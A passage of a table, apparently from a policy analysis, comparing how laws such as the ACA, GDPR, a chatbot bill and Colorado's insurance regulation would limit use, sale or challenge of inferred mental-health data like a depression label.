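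| Bar a use | Affordable Care Act, individual and small-group plans | Cannot affect the premium | Cannot affect the premium | Cannot affect the premium |
| Bar sale | Data broker bill | Broker needs authorisation to sell it | Broker probably needs authorisation to sell it | Broker needs authorisation to sell it |
| Bar sale | Chatbot bill | Provider may not sell the chat | Provider may not sell the chat, and probably may not use a depression profile | Provider might be able to sell a separate score |
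| Test outcomes | Colorado's life insurance regulation | Insurer tests only for racial disparity | Insurer tests only for racial disparity | Insurer tests only for racial disparity |
| Notice and challenge | GDPR | Applicant can see it, but cannot remove it as inaccurate | Applicant can see a depression label and dispute it | Applicant can see it, but may struggle to correct a probability |
| Notice and challenge | Proposed right to reasonable inferences | Insurer could easily show relevance | Insurer would struggle to justify a depression label | Insurer would have to show that the estimate was reliable |
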